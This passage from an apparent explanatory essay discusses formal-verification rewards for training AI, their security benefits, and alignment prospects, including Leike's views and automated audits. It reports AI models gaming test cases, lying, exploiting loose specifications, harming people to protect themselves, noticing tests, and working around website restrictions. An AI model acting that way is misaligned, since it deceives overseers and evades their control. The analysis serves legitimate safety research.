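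The competition argument is strong for conversation, research and other work without a complete specification. It is weaker for a flight controller, where a verified program may be cheaper and more reliable than a network. The argument about loops mainly applies to tools that answer general questions, which a verified flight controller does not do. Tegmark's plan could therefore let people rely on neural networks in fewer places, but it would not remove the need for alignment research. Someone also has to control the powerful network while it writes the programs.

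### Better security and less practice at cheating

Formal rewards could also make software more secure. AI models can now find security flaws very quickly, which Chlipala sees as an opportunity if developers adopt formal verification. He expects that within a few years an organisation will be able to keep rewriting its code for no more than it now pays for software subscriptions. It could then regenerate all its programs whenever someone discovered a new kind of attack.

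Secure software would make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model and for a misaligned model to break out of its test environment. But attackers can use the same AI skills, and old programs remain vulnerable until someone replaces them.

Formal rewards would also give models less practice at cheating, because a model rewarded only for proofs has no test cases to game. Leike recalls that some of the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often gamed test cases, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot.

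Answer matching can also reward bad reasoning. Cao and colleagues checked chains of reasoning that led to correct answers and formally disproved 39.3% of the steps. Some of those steps may have been disproved only because they were mistranslated into logic, but a reward for the answer alone would have reinforced every step that was actually faulty.

Zouak and colleagues found no evidence that the model had learned to exploit the checking programs. A mathematically trained member of the team reviewed 177 of the programs' verdicts. Of the 101 counterexamples that the programs had accepted, two were wrong. This is encouraging, but the model was small and the training run took only about nine hours. Tan's Dafny model, described earlier, learned to exploit loose specifications, so formal rewards reduce cheating only when the specifications are good.

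### Leike's case that alignment looks solvable

Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks people only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. That researcher could then work on aligning a superintelligence. People could still understand its work, because it would be about as capable as they are and would work in their own field.

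His optimism rests partly on automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third model grades the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. Simple changes to the training data almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour, in which an agent harms people to protect itself or its goals. Anthropic also removed data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested, and the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved.

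If Leike is right, the skills that formal rewards teach will help alignment research a great deal. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike also says the team spends only a small part of its time on decisions based on research taste. He thinks models could partly make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

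But a decision can take little time and still determine whether the rest of the work is useful. A team that chooses the wrong test for deception may spend months improving its score on that test. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that researchers make such decisions throughout their work, such as what to plot, so reviewers can't check them all separately. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about safety assessments.

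Good audit results also don't rule out misbehaviour elsewhere. In the incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026, described in the previous section, Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites. Leike himself says that alignment is still in "easy mode" because people can understand what models do, and that aligning much more capable systems remains unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, likewise describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

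### Better rewards and more training

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether a formal reward is better than a hackable one for the same task, and whether more training on formally gradable tasks is good overall.

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 programming tasks and can grade the model's programs with either tests or proofs. If the specifications are good, proofs are the safer choice because they reward fewer wrong programs. But they may also give a weaker learning signal.

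Now suppose that proofs make grading so reliable that the company adds a million more tasks. This is a decision to build a more capable model, and whether it is good depends on what the model learns, who uses it, and whether alignment research keeps up. Better grading can lead to more training because a reward that is harder to hack lets a company train for longer before the results deteriorate.

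Avoiding formal rewards wouldn't necessarily slow AI progress, though. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model and chat prompts produced almost the same gains in maths and code. If companies would otherwise use rewards that are easier to hack, rejecting formal rewards could leave them with models that are nearly as capable but more likely to cheat.

Developers have some control over this balance because they choose the tasks. They could use proofs for programming tasks that they would train on anyway, and add tasks that mainly help with safety, such as verifying sandboxes or finding compact proofs about neural networks. Wehner also suggests giving safety researchers early access to new models, perhaps a month before the company uses them to improve capabilities. A less cautious competitor could ignore these measures. This is one reason Carlsmith thinks restraint in developing more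 capable AI, probably supported by norms and laws, would be important even if people automated alignment research.
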